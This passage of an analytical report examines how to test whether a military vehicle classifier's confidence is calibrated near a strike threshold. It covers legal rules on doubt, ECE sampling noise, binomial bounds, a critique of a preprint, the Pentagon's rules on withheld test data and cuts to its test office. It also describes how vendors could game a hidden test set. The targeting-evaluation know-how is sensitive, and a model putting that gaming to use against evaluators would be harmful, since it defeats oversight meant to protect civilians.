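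Their alternative allows any correction but requires the user to round the probabilities before acting on them, which groups objects much as the bins of a reliability diagram do. The estimation error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of images, so halving the error takes about four times as many images, compared with eight times for a comparable version of binned ECE. But the guarantee is loose for this purpose. If the measure is 0.03, the user's loss could be as high as 0.12, twelve times the loss from classifier B.

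None of these methods replaces a direct count of errors just above the threshold. They are less useful to a military buyer with a single known threshold than to a vendor that sells one classifier to many users who weigh errors differently.

### The legal rules on doubt

The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must consider that person a civilian. Article 52 has a similar rule for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. An attacker who doubts whether such an object is being used to contribute effectively to military action must presume that it is not.

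The rule in Article 52 concerns both what an object is and how people are using it. Even a perfectly calibrated label can't show how an object is being used, as with the vehicle that US forces attacked during the al-Baghdadi raid.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military one. They are therefore legally required to look again whenever feasible, even if the probability that the target is military is already above the strike threshold.

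Israel and the United States are not parties to the protocol, but both accept that attackers must distinguish civilians from military targets. Earlier editions of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. The July 2023 revision requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Neither the manual nor the protocol attaches a percentage to this presumption.

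### Can a number express legal doubt?

States don't take "doubt" to mean any probability below 1, a reading that would make almost every attack illegal. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the rule in Article 50 applies only where substantial doubt remains. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether it was reasonable to believe that the person targeted was a combatant. Both standards allow some risk of error, which a numerical threshold would quantify.

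A numerical threshold would also let an outsider check whether the military kept to it. Any software that sorts objects into targets and non-targets contains a threshold. If commanders and lawyers don't choose it, an engineer will, perhaps without knowing its legal significance. Fixing the number prevents officers from lowering the standard when they run short of targets, as Abraham's sources say they did in Gaza.

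The main argument against the cost rule is that it lets a target's value offset doubt about whether the target is lawful. If a target is so valuable that missing it would be as bad as a wrongful strike, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.50, and the rule permits an attack on someone who is as likely as not to be a civilian. Under the law, an attacker weighs military advantage against harm to bystanders only after establishing that the target itself is lawful, and the doubt rules contain no exception for valuable targets.

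A second objection is that a commander has to consider all the available information, while a classifier's confidence reflects only its inputs. A recent report that a school has reopened should change the decision, whatever the image classifier outputs. Calibration is also a property of groups, but a commander who approves a strike has to judge a particular target. Zhao and colleagues warn against reading their guarantees as promises about individual cases.

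These objections are strong if a military uses the threshold to authorise attacks, but weaker if it uses the threshold only to rule them out. It could set a legal minimum that doesn't fall for more valuable targets, use the cost rule only to raise the threshold above that minimum, and still require a person to verify each object that passes. The IDF says its procedures require this kind of verification, but the reported 20 seconds per target would make it a formality.

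Even a minimum probability protects civilians only if the classifier's probabilities are calibrated where that minimum applies. Software that enforced a minimum of 0.95 would have let all 200 objects through, including the 20 civilian ones.

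## A small acceptance test with few rare targets

Checking a classifier's confidence near a strike threshold takes labelled images, and a buyer may have few of them. Suppose a contract requires an ECE of at most 0.02. The tester has 300 labelled images, of which 50 show launchers, the rare target, and 250 show other vehicles. The contract doesn't specify how many bins to use or how sure the tester must be. Unless stated otherwise, each image shows a different vehicle in a different place.

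### Why a calibrated classifier would fail

Suppose the classifier is perfectly calibrated and gives every label a confidence close to 0.80. The tester sorts the images by confidence into 15 bins of 20. On average 16 of the 20 labels in a bin are right, but the number varies by chance, and it is exactly 16 only 22 percent of the time. The average distance from 16 is 1.4 labels, so the average gap between accuracy and confidence is 1.4/20, or 0.07. Because ECE averages absolute gaps, the expected measured ECE is also 0.07, although the true ECE is 0.

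To pass, the 15 distances would have to add up to six labels or fewer. That happens about once in 18,000 tests.

For bins that each hold the same number of images, a good approximation is

expected ECE of a calibrated classifier ≈ 0.8 × √(p(1 − p) × B / n)

where p is the accuracy, B the number of bins and n the number of images. The table gives the expected ECE for 300 images and an accuracy of 0.80.

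| Bins | Images per bin | Expected measured ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 60 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.057 |
| 15 | 20 | 0.070 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.097 |

With 15 bins, the expected ECE falls to 0.02 at about 3,800 images, but the calibrated classifier would still fail about half the time. The test would need about 6,700 images for the classifier to pass 95 percent of the time.

The tester can allow for this noise by simulation, as Lee and colleagues recommend. The tester keeps the classifier's confidences, randomly marks each label right or wrong using its confidence as the probability that it is right, and computes the ECE. After repeating this several thousand times, the tester rejects the classifier only if its measured ECE is higher than 95 percent of the simulated ones. In this case the cut-off is about 0.095. The calibrated classifier now usually passes, but so do many poorly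 calibrated ones. A classifier that is overconfident by 0.05 in every bin has a true ECE of 2.5 times the contract's limit, but the tester would reject it only about a third of the time.

Another option is to subtract the expected noise. Lee and colleagues do this for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. Each bin, weighted by its share of the images, contributes

(average of (Y − p))² − (sum of (Y − p)²) / n²

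where Y is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one, p is the confidence and n is the number of images in the bin. A bin of 20 labels at 0.80 contributes 0.005 if 18 are right and −0.008 if 16 are right. For a calibrated classifier, these contributions average zero. Lee and colleagues know of no way to correct the ordinary ECE, with its absolute gaps, in the same manner. They also construct a case in which the uncorrected squared estimate is lower, on average, for a miscalibrated classifier than for a calibrated one.

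Noise can matter even in much larger tests. Lee and colleagues tested a ResNet on 8,000 photographs after applying several calibration corrections. With one correction, the ECE was 0.0184 and their test found no significant miscalibration. With another, the ECE was lower, at 0.0157, but a different test found significant miscalibration. The second correction needed its own test because it outputs only a few distinct values, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, a buyer comparing only the ECEs would have preferred the version that failed its test.

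### Why a miscalibrated classifier could pass

A vendor could avoid most of the noise by using very few bins. Suppose the vendor cuts the range from 0 to 1 into two equal bins, and all the classifier's confidences are above 0.5. All 300 labels then fall into one bin, and ECE is just the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy.

Now suppose the classifier gives half its labels a confidence of 0.98 but is right on only 88 percent of them. It gives the other half 0.62 and is right on 72 percent. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so the opposite errors cancel in the single bin, although the true ECE is 0.10. This classifier would meet the contract's limit about 66 percent of the time, and a perfectly calibrated one with the same confidences about 71 percent, so the test barely distinguishes the two.

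The tester could reveal the problem by putting the two groups in separate bins. Among 150 labels with a confidence of 0.98, the tester would expect three mistakes but find about 18.

### What 50 launchers can show

The rare class needs its own result, and 50 images are too few for reliability diagrams. But the tester can count errors and calculate an exact binomial bound. Suppose the classifier labels all 50 launchers correctly. If its true error rate on launchers is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)⁵⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

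q = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058

A perfect score on 50 launchers is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8 percent. The bound rises to 9.1 percent with one error, 12.1 percent with two, and 19.9 percent with five.

The next table shows how many cases the tester needs to establish a lower error rate.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
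| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

A rule that allows no errors can reject good classifiers. One with a true error rate of 0.2 percent, well under the 1 percent limit, would make at least one mistake in 299 cases about 45 percent of the time. Allowing a few errors in a larger test makes such rejections rarer.

These bounds concern launchers that the classifier misses. A wrongful strike results from the opposite mistake, when the classifier labels another vehicle "launcher". If it makes no such mistake on the 250 other vehicles, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent. Suppose 1 object in 100 in the field is a launcher. Then 10,000 objects would include 100 launchers and produce up to 118 false alarms, so the label "launcher" might be right only 46 percent of the time, even if the classifier had made no mistakes on the 300 test images.

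High-confidence labels have the same problem. Suppose 60 labels have a confidence above 0.95, with an average of 0.98, and all 60 are right. The error rate among such labels could still be as high as 4.9 percent, so the test supports an accuracy of only 95.1 percent, less than the average confidence of 98 percent. If 30 of the 60 labels are "launcher", the error rate for "launcher" labels could be as high as 9.5 percent, so even a perfect result would not show that "launcher" labels above the strike threshold are right 95 percent of the time.

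### Ten views of one launcher

The binomial bounds assume that results on different images are independent. Repeated views of one vehicle, such as MSTAR's images of its only BTR70, break this assumption. For instance, the classifier may misclassify a launcher from every angle because of an unusual fitting.

Suppose the 50 launcher images show five launchers from ten angles each. A standard approximation gives the number of independent cases that the images are worth:

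effective cases = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of images, k is the number of images per vehicle, and ρ is the correlation between the results on two images of the same vehicle. If ρ is 0.5, the 50 images count as about nine independent cases, and a perfect score is consistent with an error rate of up to 28 percent. If ρ is 1, they count as five, and the upper bound is 45 percent.

A test with no errors gives no information about ρ, because every result is the same. A cautious tester therefore counts vehicles instead of images. Extra views can still reveal an angle at which the classifier fails, but they can't substitute for testing a sixth launcher.

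### Miscalibration that no test can detect

More data would reduce all these bounds, but more data alone isn't enough to verify calibration in general. Suppose a classifier's confidences are spread over a million narrow strips between 0.80 and 0.90. Accuracy is 0.1 above confidence in half of the strips and 0.1 below it in the rest, in a pattern nobody knows. The true ECE is 0.1, but 300 images will almost always fall into 300 different strips, each equally likely to be of either kind. The labels will therefore be right about as often as the confidences imply, and the classifier will look calibrated. A tester who collected enough images to fill a million strips would have the same problem if there were a billion.

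Lee and colleagues prove this, assuming only that the gap between accuracy and confidence varies continuously with confidence. In the worst case, any test that wrongly rejects calibrated classifiers at most 5 percent of the time will miss a calibration error of 0.1 or more at least 95 percent of the time, however many images it uses. Rejecting one classifier in 20 at random, without looking at the data, would do as well.

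Real networks probably don't behave like this, so people usually assume that the gap changes gradually, no faster than some fixed multiple of the change in confidence. Under that assumption, Lee and colleagues prove that for a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the label was right, the smallest calibration error a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5). With the unknown constant set to 1, the smallest detectable error is 0.10 for 300 images, and detecting an error of 0.02 takes about 17,700 images. For full calibration over ten classes, the exponent is −2/13, and by the same calculation detecting an error of 0.02 takes about 110 billion images.

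Their test, T-Cal, reaches this limit to within a small extra factor, and using it doesn't require knowing how gradual the changes are. It computes the noise-corrected error with 2, 4, 8 and more bins and rejects the classifier if any result is too large to be due to chance. In simulations with 10,000 cases, it detected rapidly alternating errors that tests with a fixed number of bins missed.

When T-Cal doesn't reject a classifier, Lee and colleagues conclude only that there is no significant evidence of miscalibration. With 300 images, the test can detect only large errors, so it will often find no such evidence. A contract that required a classifier to "pass T-Cal" would therefore give the vendor an incentive to keep the test set small.

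### How accurately anyone can measure ECE

The contract sets a numerical limit, so the tester has to estimate the ECE as well as detect that it isn't zero. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, an unreviewed preprint from April, argues that no method can guarantee an average error much below

(L × e / m)^(1/3)

where e is the classifier's error rate and m is the number of labelled images. L limits how fast the gap between accuracy and confidence can change. With L = 1, the gaps at confidences of 0.90 and 0.95 can differ by at most 0.05. The formula omits a constant, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

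With L = 1, an error rate of 0.1 and 300 images, the floor is 0.07, which is 3.5 times the contract's limit of 0.02. Reducing it to 0.02 takes L × e / 0.02³, or 12,500 labels. If the class makes up 1 in 100 objects, a random sample would need 1.25 million objects to include that many examples of it. In the invented test, the 50 launchers alone give a floor of 0.13.

The formula comes from balancing two errors. If the tester uses B bins, opposite gaps inside a bin can cancel and hide an error of up to L/B. Sampling noise adds about √(eB/m), which grows with the number of bins. The two errors are equal, at about 0.07 each, when B is (L²m/e)^(1/3), or about 14 here. Their sum is 0.14, twice the quoted floor, which shows how much the omitted constants can matter.

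L is also hard to know. Wang estimated it for language models answering exam questions, and two tables in the preprint give 2.45 and 5.00 for the same model on the same questions. With L = 5, the contract would require 62,500 labels instead of 12,500.

Wang summarises the result by saying that better models are harder to audit. Whether this is true depends on the buyer's tolerance. If the tolerance stays at 0.02, a classifier with fewer errors needs fewer labels. The number of labels rises only if the buyer wants the measurement error to be about as small as the classifier's error rate, e. The test then needs L/e² labels, which for L = 1 is 100 at an error rate of 0.1 and 10,000 at 0.01.

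Wang's preprint opens with the ECE of about 0.012 that Guo and colleagues measured on CIFAR-100 after temperature scaling. Wang places this below the noise floor, which the formula puts at about 0.03 for that test. A simpler calculation also supports the concern, since a perfectly calibrated network with 72 percent accuracy could have an expected ECE of up to 0.014 on 10,000 images with 15 bins. The published figure therefore can't be used to tell good calibration from perfect calibration, though the fall from 0.165 was far too large to be noise.

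### Problems in the proofs

The binning calculation, which shows that a tester can reach an error of this order, is standard. The claim that no tester can do better is less secure. Wang states two of its limits. The claim assumes that many of the confidences lie close to 1 − e, and a logarithmic factor still separates the best known method from the proven lower bound.

The preprint offers three derivations of the floor, and two fail as written. One compares many patterns in which accuracy lies a fixed amount h above or below confidence. All these patterns have an ECE of h, and a tester who always answered "h" would be right, so the comparison can't show that ECE is hard to estimate.

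The other ends by subtracting one term from another. At the number of strips Wang chooses, the first term is of order (e/m)^(1/2) and the subtracted term is of order (e/m)^(1/6), which is larger. With e = 0.1 and m = 300, these are 0.018 and 0.26. The resulting floor is negative, so it rules out nothing.

The third derivation takes its cube-root rate from a 1999 theorem by Lepski, Nemirovski and Spokoiny about a closely related problem, estimating the average absolute size of an unknown curve from noisy data. The rate is plausible, but a buyer shouldn't cite 12,500 as a proven minimum. The figure also describes the worst case, and a classifier whose gap is nearly the same at every confidence is much easier to measure.

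Wang also claims that a method without true labels can't measure calibration, whether it uses the classifier's own outputs or another model's. The proof compares a calibrated classifier with one whose accuracy is 1 higher than its confidence, which is impossible because its accuracy would be above 100 percent. The argument still works if the example is changed. If a classifier gives every label a confidence of 0.80, its outputs are the same whether it is right 80 percent of the time or never. The ECE is 0 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, so any estimate from the outputs alone must be wrong by at least 0.4 in one of them.

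A buyer can still use the corrected claim to reject a vendor's offer to verify calibration by using a second network to check the first. The claim doesn't rule out methods that add assumptions, such as the one described earlier for estimating a changed base rate from unlabelled images.

Wang's supporting experiment is weak. Wang tests whether a model's confidence correlates with the size of its calibration gap, and finds no significant correlation for most models. But Wang calculates each correlation across confidence bins, and some of the published values match what only three bins would give. With three points, even a strong relationship would rarely be significant.

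The preprint also contains smaller mistakes. In one example, Wang states that fitting a temperature is about 20 times as efficient as estimating ECE, but the preprint's own formula gives an error only 1.7 times smaller. The reference list names the wrong co-authors for one of the main papers on testing calibration.

### Measuring a smoother kind of calibration error

*Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2024) replaces ECE with the distance to calibration, which is roughly how far the classifier's probabilities are, on average, from those of the nearest calibrated predictor. The classifier with a million strips is very close to calibrated by this measure, because moving each confidence by about a ten-millionth merges neighbouring strips, and their opposite errors cancel.

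In practice the tester computes the smooth calibration error, which is always within a constant factor of that distance:

smooth calibration error = max over w of |average of (Y − p) × w(p)|

The weight w lies between −1 and 1 and can't change faster than the confidence p does, so it can't follow errors that alternate rapidly.

Hu and colleagues prove that about 1/ε² samples are enough to tell a perfectly calibrated predictor from one at least ε away from calibration, with a two-thirds chance of a correct answer. For ε = 0.02, this is 2,500 samples, again ignoring constant factors. They also prove that the equivalent test for binned ECE needs at least about 1/ε^2.5 samples, or 17,700 for the same ε. Repeating the test on fresh data and taking the majority answer makes it more reliable.

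A contract can't demand perfect calibration, so a test that tolerates some error is more useful. The tester accepts the classifier if its distance from perfect calibration is at or below a lower limit, and rejects it if the distance is at or above a higher one. The test can use the smooth calibration error if the higher limit is at least four times the lower, and a slower method works for closer limits. The number of samples needed depends on the gap between the limits. For limits of 0.02 and 0.08 it is about 280, ignoring constant factors, so a 300-image test might be large enough if those factors turn out to be small.

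But a buyer who replaces ECE with smooth calibration error also needs to change the limit. The earlier classifier, with confidences of 0.62 and 0.98, has a true ECE of 0.10. Its two confidences are 0.36 apart, so the weights can differ by at most 0.36, and its smooth calibration error is 0.05 × 0.36 = 0.018. The classifier would therefore pass if the contract kept the limit at 0.02.

The 1/ε² figure also doesn't apply to every form of the distance. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) cites a result by Qiao that a direct estimate of the distance to calibration needs about 1/ε³ samples to converge, or 125,000 for ε = 0.02. A vendor who quotes the 1/ε² figure should be using the smooth calibration error or the related distance that Hu and colleagues define from the predictions alone.

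A pass supports the claim that the confidences are close to calibrated over all the test images together, but it doesn't show whether they are close to calibrated for launchers specifically or above 0.95.

### Fitting a slope and an intercept

The tester can also assume a simple shape for the miscalibration. A method that Cox proposed in 1958 fits two numbers, a and b, to the results:

log-odds of a right label = a + b × log-odds of the stated confidence

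A calibrated classifier has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means accuracy rises less than confidence does, so high confidences tend to be too high. With two classes, temperature scaling makes the same correction but fixes a at 0 and sets b to 1/T.

The tester estimates only two numbers, so their error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of images, and the tester needs no bins. With 300 images, a calibrated classifier's estimated slope would usually lie between 0.65 and 1.35. The classifier with confidences of 0.62 and 0.98, which passed the single-bin test, has a slope of 0.31, so this test would almost certainly catch it.

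If a classifier reports about 0.80 confidence in every label, the tester has no slope to fit and can count the correct labels instead. With 300 labels, the tester would reject the classifier if 228 or fewer were correct, which would happen less than 5 percent of the time if its true accuracy were 0.80. This test would reject a classifier with a true accuracy of 0.75 about 68 percent of the time, twice as often as the simulated ECE cut-off did.

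A pass is evidence that the classifier has no large overall tendency towards overconfidence or underconfidence. Lee and colleagues found that the slope-and-intercept test misses alternating errors even in large samples. It can also miss overconfidence in launcher labels if truck labels are underconfident. Fitting the launchers separately would help, but they make up only a sixth of the images, so the slope would be about 2.4 times less precise.

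### Choosing what to label

Instead of labelling images at random, the tester can run the classifier on thousands of unlabelled images, which takes little compute, and then pay analysts to label only those with confidence in a chosen range. If 60 of 300 randomly chosen images have confidence above 0.95, and the true accuracy in that range is 0.95, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 0.028. Choosing all 300 images from that range reduces it to 0.013.

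Wang claims a much larger benefit if the tester may choose confidence levels as results come in. The floor would become √(e/m), which doesn't depend on L. For an error rate of 0.1, estimating the ECE to within 0.02 would then take about 250 labels, so the contract's 300 images would be enough. But the proof wrongly assumes that a gradually changing gap can stay close to zero only over a narrow range of confidence. For any well-calibrated classifier, the gap stays close to zero over the whole range. In Wang's tests on three language models, choosing the levels reduced the estimation error to less than 0.01 with 2,000 labels. A buyer can expect some benefit, but can't rely on 250 labels being enough.

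The tester still has to choose images at random within the range, and the result applies only to that range. To estimate the overall ECE, the tester would need labels from every range and would have to weight each range's result by its share of the outputs.

Oversampling rare targets works in a similar way. A tester needs 1.25 million labels if launchers turn up by chance, at a rate of 1 in 100. By the same formula, a tester who can collect launchers deliberately needs about 12,500 of them. That is still far more than most buyers could find, and a later section considers whether simulated images can make up part of the shortage. The enriched test set also needs the base-rate correction described earlier.

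Adding launchers to the test improves the estimate of the miss rate but not of the false alarm rate. Suppose the classifier detects every launcher and 1 vehicle in 100 is a launcher. For the "launcher" label to be right 95 percent of the time, the false alarm rate has to be below 0.053 percent. To establish this, the tester has to run the classifier on about 5,600 vehicles that aren't launchers and get no false alarms.

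### Checking many groups at once

A buyer may want calibration for each class, sensor and season at the same time. Researchers call this multicalibration. Okoroafor gives bounds for checking a predictor that someone else trained, which is the buyer's position. The number of samples needed to estimate the error within ε is at most about

(d + v) / ε²

where v is the number of different confidence values the system can output and d, the VC dimension, measures how varied the groups are. A list of 32 groups has a d of at most 5. With 15 confidence values and ε = 0.02, this comes to 50,000 samples, without constants and logarithms. A stricter version, which looks for the worst group separately at each confidence value, replaces d + v with d × v and takes about 190,000.

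The definition weights each group's error by the group's size, so a classifier can meet the limit and still be badly calibrated on rare targets. If launchers are 1 percent of the sample and everything else is calibrated, the launchers can add at most 0.01 to the error, even if every launcher result is completely wrong. The classifier would still pass a limit of 0.02. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.02 among the launchers, ε would have to be 0.0002, which takes about 500 million samples. If the tester oversamples launchers until they are half the test set, ε can be 0.01, and the number of samples falls to 200,000. A multicalibration figure therefore supports a claim about a rare group only if the report also gives that group's share of the test set.

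### Testing only for overconfidence above the threshold

For a buyer with one strike threshold, the test that needs the least data checks only whether labels with confidence above the threshold are wrong more often than that confidence implies. It averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over that one range, which is fixed in advance, so it needs no assumption about how gradually the gap changes.

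Suppose again that 60 labels have confidences above 0.95 that average 0.98. If those confidences are justified, four or more errors occur about 3 percent of the time. A tester who rejects the classifier at four or more errors would reject it about 86 percent of the time if its true accuracy on such labels were 0.90, but only 35 percent of the time if it were 0.95. A pass therefore supports the claim that the classifier isn't grossly overconfident on these labels.

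That rule favors the vendor when the evidence is unclear. The buyer can instead require evidence that accuracy above the threshold is at least 95 percent. With 59 labels, the classifier must make no errors to pass, and one with a true accuracy of 98 percent would pass only 30 percent of the time. With 234 labels, it can make up to six errors. A classifier with a true accuracy of 98 percent would then pass about 81 percent of the time, and one below 95 percent would pass less than 5 percent of the time.

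The buyer can use this claim, but it averages over all confidences above the threshold and doesn't show how the classifier performs just above it. Testing the claim also uses most of the 300 labels, which leaves few for testing lower confidences. To make the same claim about "launcher" labels alone, the tester would need 234 independent objects that the classifier labels "launcher" with confidence above 0.95, but the test set contains only 50 launchers.

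## The Pentagon test manual and data that vendors may not see

The calculations in the previous section assumed that the vendor had never seen the 300 test images. If the vendor has seen them, a low ECE may show only that the vendor adjusted the classifier's confidence to fit them. *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, requires military testers to withhold some test data from AI developers. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, so it covers vehicle classifiers. It excludes generative AI, so it may not cover some models that combine images and language.

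### Four kinds of dataset

The manual separates data by purpose and by who may see them.

| Dataset | Purpose | Does the developer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Yes |
| Validation | Choosing settings during development | Yes |
| Test | Checking the finished model | Yes, shared with the testers |
| Independent test | Judging how the model will perform in operation | No |

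Validation data come from the same population as the training data, and the shared test data may too. The independent test dataset must represent operational conditions and include examples unlike the training data, and it may contain synthetic images.

The independent data must also have "no common instance" with the other three datasets, but the manual doesn't define an instance. If an instance is a single image, a tester could follow the rule and still use new images of the same BTR70 the developer trained on, as the standard MSTAR test does. The tester should therefore keep every vehicle and site in the independent data out of the other datasets.

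The program manager, who runs the purchase, sets up a "trusted agent" together with the military test organisations. The agent helps them develop, choose and withhold the test data. The manual doesn't define the term in its glossary or require the agent to be independent of the program manager. A manager whose program is late has a reason to want the system to pass, so the agent should report to the testers.

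The testers, on the other hand, see much of the vendor's work. The program manager has to give them the training data, the trained models and the technical specifications. The testers also advise on contract terms that would give them the network's weights and training settings. They can search the training data for independent test images that have reached the developer, and use the weights to compute adversarial patterns for the delivered network.

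The manual requires counter-AI testing in tests of survivability and lethality. This testing includes evasion (deceiving the system with altered inputs) and data poisoning (tampering with the data used to build or test it). For operational tests in general, the manual lists robustness against adversarial inputs only as one example of what testers should evaluate, but it requires test plans to account for conditions that could push a system outside its expected limits, such as malicious data poisoning.

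### Accuracy, precision and recall

Test plans must include "model metrics such as accuracy, precision, and recall". For launchers, precision is the share of "launcher" labels that are right, and recall is the share of launchers that the classifier finds. A classifier could do well on all three metrics while reporting 0.99 confidence in every label. The manual never mentions calibration, even in its glossary, and it uses the word "confidence" only once, to mean the user's trust in the system.

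The list of metrics is open, however, and plans must explain how testers will derive others for each system. Testers who already measure precision need only save the confidence of each label to measure calibration too. They can calculate precision for just the "launcher" labels above the engagement threshold and subtract it from the average confidence of those labels. The difference is the overconfidence that matters most for a strike, which was 0.78 in the earlier truck and launcher example.

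The manual also tells testers to consider the effects of compressing a model for different hardware, and it warns that repeated training on the same data can produce different models. Compression and retraining can both change calibration, so a calibration result applies only to the version tested.

### Why withholding matters more for calibration than for accuracy

A vendor that has the labeled test images can't easily raise accuracy on them without training on them, and testers can check the training data for those images. Calibration is much easier to adjust. By fitting a single temperature, the vendor can bring average confidence close to accuracy on any data it has seen, without adding that data to the training set.

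Suppose a classifier with two labels reports a confidence of 0.95 on every image. At a new site it is right 75 percent of the time, so its ECE is 0.20. If the vendor has labelled images from that site, it can fit a temperature of 2.68, which lowers the confidence to 0.75 and the ECE to 0. At another site, the adjusted classifier still reports 0.75 but is right 60 percent of the time, so its ECE is 0.15.

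The correction helps at both sites, and it isn't dishonest. Without it, the gap at the second site would have been 0.35. But the test no longer shows how overconfident the classifier is in a place the vendor hasn't prepared for. If the testers had withheld the images, they would have measured a gap of 0.20 and known to expect overconfidence at other sites.

More flexible corrections can make the result meaningless. The perfectly calibrated classifier from the previous section had a measured ECE of about 0.07 on 300 images in 15 bins because of noise. A vendor with the labels could replace the confidences in each bin with the share of images in that bin that were classified correctly. The ECE on those images would then be exactly 0, but the true ECE on new images would rise from 0 to about 0.07.

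An ECE from the shared test dataset is therefore weak evidence of calibration, and testers should measure calibration on the independent dataset. They should run the delivered system unchanged before fitting any correction. If it needs a new temperature, they can fit one on half of the withheld images and check it on the other half.

### How repeated submissions leak a hidden test set

Withholding the images isn't enough if the vendor can keep submitting new versions and receiving exact results. In the two-site example, a single result would reveal the classifier's accuracy on the withheld images. The vendor knows that the classifier always reports 0.95, so an ECE of 0.20 means that its accuracy is 0.75.

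A vendor can also use submissions to learn about particular conditions. Suppose 200 of 1,000 hidden images show snow, and the classifier reports 0.95 on all 1,000. It is right on 60 percent of the snowy images and 91 percent of the others, so the ECE is 0.10. The vendor then submits a version that differs only in reporting 0.60 whenever it detects snow. The ECE falls to 0.03, and the vendor learns that the hidden set contains snowy images and that the classifier does badly on them.

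Even a vendor who learns nothing from the replies can pass by luck. In the previous section's test of 60 high-confidence labels, a classifier with a true accuracy of 0.90 passed about 14 percent of the time. If a vendor submitted five such versions and their mistakes were unrelated, at least one would pass 52 percent of the time. Real versions share many mistakes, so the chance would be lower.

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of attempts and return only "pass" or "fail". Suppose the buyer accepts a classifier only if it makes no errors above the threshold, and wants at most a 5 percent chance of accepting one whose true accuracy there is below 95 percent. If the vendor gets one attempt, the tester needs 59 labeled images above the threshold. If the vendor gets three, each attempt can have at most a 5/3 percent chance of an undeserved pass, which requires 80 labeled images. The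 guarantee holds even if the tester reuses the same images, because before each new attempt the vendor learns only that the previous version failed.

More detailed feedback increases the number of labels needed. If the tester also returned the ECE to three decimal places, each reply could have about 1,000 possible values, and the vendor's third version could be any of a million. The same worst-case guarantee would then require about 330 labels.

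The tester can also refresh the data. The manual lists expanding the independent test dataset as something an evaluation may include, but this leaves the old images in the set. Suppose a vendor has fitted the classifier to 300 old images, so that the gap on them is now 0, and the gap on 100 new images is 0.15. The gap across all 400 images is less than 0.04, so the tester needs to report the results for the new images separately.

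The manual sets no limit on submissions and no rule about feedback. It allows developers to repeat training and checking until the model reaches the required metrics. This is normal practice with validation data, but if the independent data were used in this repeated checking, they would gradually stop being independent.

### NIST's face recognition tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face recognition software on hidden data for years. Developers send it compiled programs with a standard interface, and NIST runs them on its own computers, using photographs that the developers never receive. It limits how often a developer can submit and publishes the results under the developer's name. For a 2019 study of demographic differences, it ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs.

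A military tester could handle a vehicle classifier the same way. The vendor would supply a compiled program and keep the source code and training method secret, while the tester would keep the images secret. The tester would have to run the program on an offline computer and erase the computer afterwards, since the program could otherwise send the images out or store them. However, a compiled program gives the tester less access than the manual's provisions do, and makes it harder to compute the most damaging adversarial patterns.

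NIST's tests are a precedent for the procedure but not for measuring calibration. Face recognition programs usually output a similarity score that isn't meant as a probability, so NIST measures error rates at chosen thresholds. A calibration test would also require the classifier to return its probability for every label. The larger difference is that governments collect millions of identified faces through visas and arrests, but have no similar way to collect images of foreign missile launchers.

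### The manual's status and the cuts to the test office

The manual still appears to be in force. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, an official list from the Department of War (the administration's current name for the Department of Defense), includes it with no changes. The list's latest entry is dated 10 July 2026. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, has entries up to April 2026 and shows no new operational test policy after December 2024.

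The manual doesn't cover every system, though. The policy applies to new programs and to older ones when they update their test plans, according to *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which wrote the manual. DOT&E also approves exceptions for the weapons on its oversight list.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian staff to 30. Counts of the earlier staff differ. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists 89 civilian positions before the cut and 45 in January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorised positions before the cut, and a defence official told DefenseScoop that 82 civilians worked there. Based on these counts, the initial reduction was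 between 63 and 76 percent.

The oversight list fell from 265 programs to 173 in a year, partly because some programs had finished testing or been cancelled. GAO concluded that the cuts raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls, but Military Times notes that GAO didn't identify a case where this had happened. Checking a vendor's calibration takes statistical skill and time, and DOT&E now has less of both for each program.

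The cuts also showed a risk of letting a contractor hold the test data. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation, managed DOT&E's raw test data until Hegseth's order ended its support. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), citing GAO, says that DOT&E staff had no access to the central data for about two months. A withheld test set could become inaccessible in the same way if the trusted agent were a contractor with the only copy.

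Congress has since required the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job, but according to the letter, it isn't doing so. By 31 July 2026, DOT&E had also removed its unclassified annual reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Outsiders have therefore lost one of the few places where they might have read how it tests AI.

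Other changes in 2026 could weaken the manual without amending it. In January Hegseth named test and evaluation among the barriers to deploying AI, according to the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He gave a new team the power to waive requirements that aren't in statute. The team could presumably waive the rule on withheld data, because that rule is only in the manual. No such waiver appears to be public.

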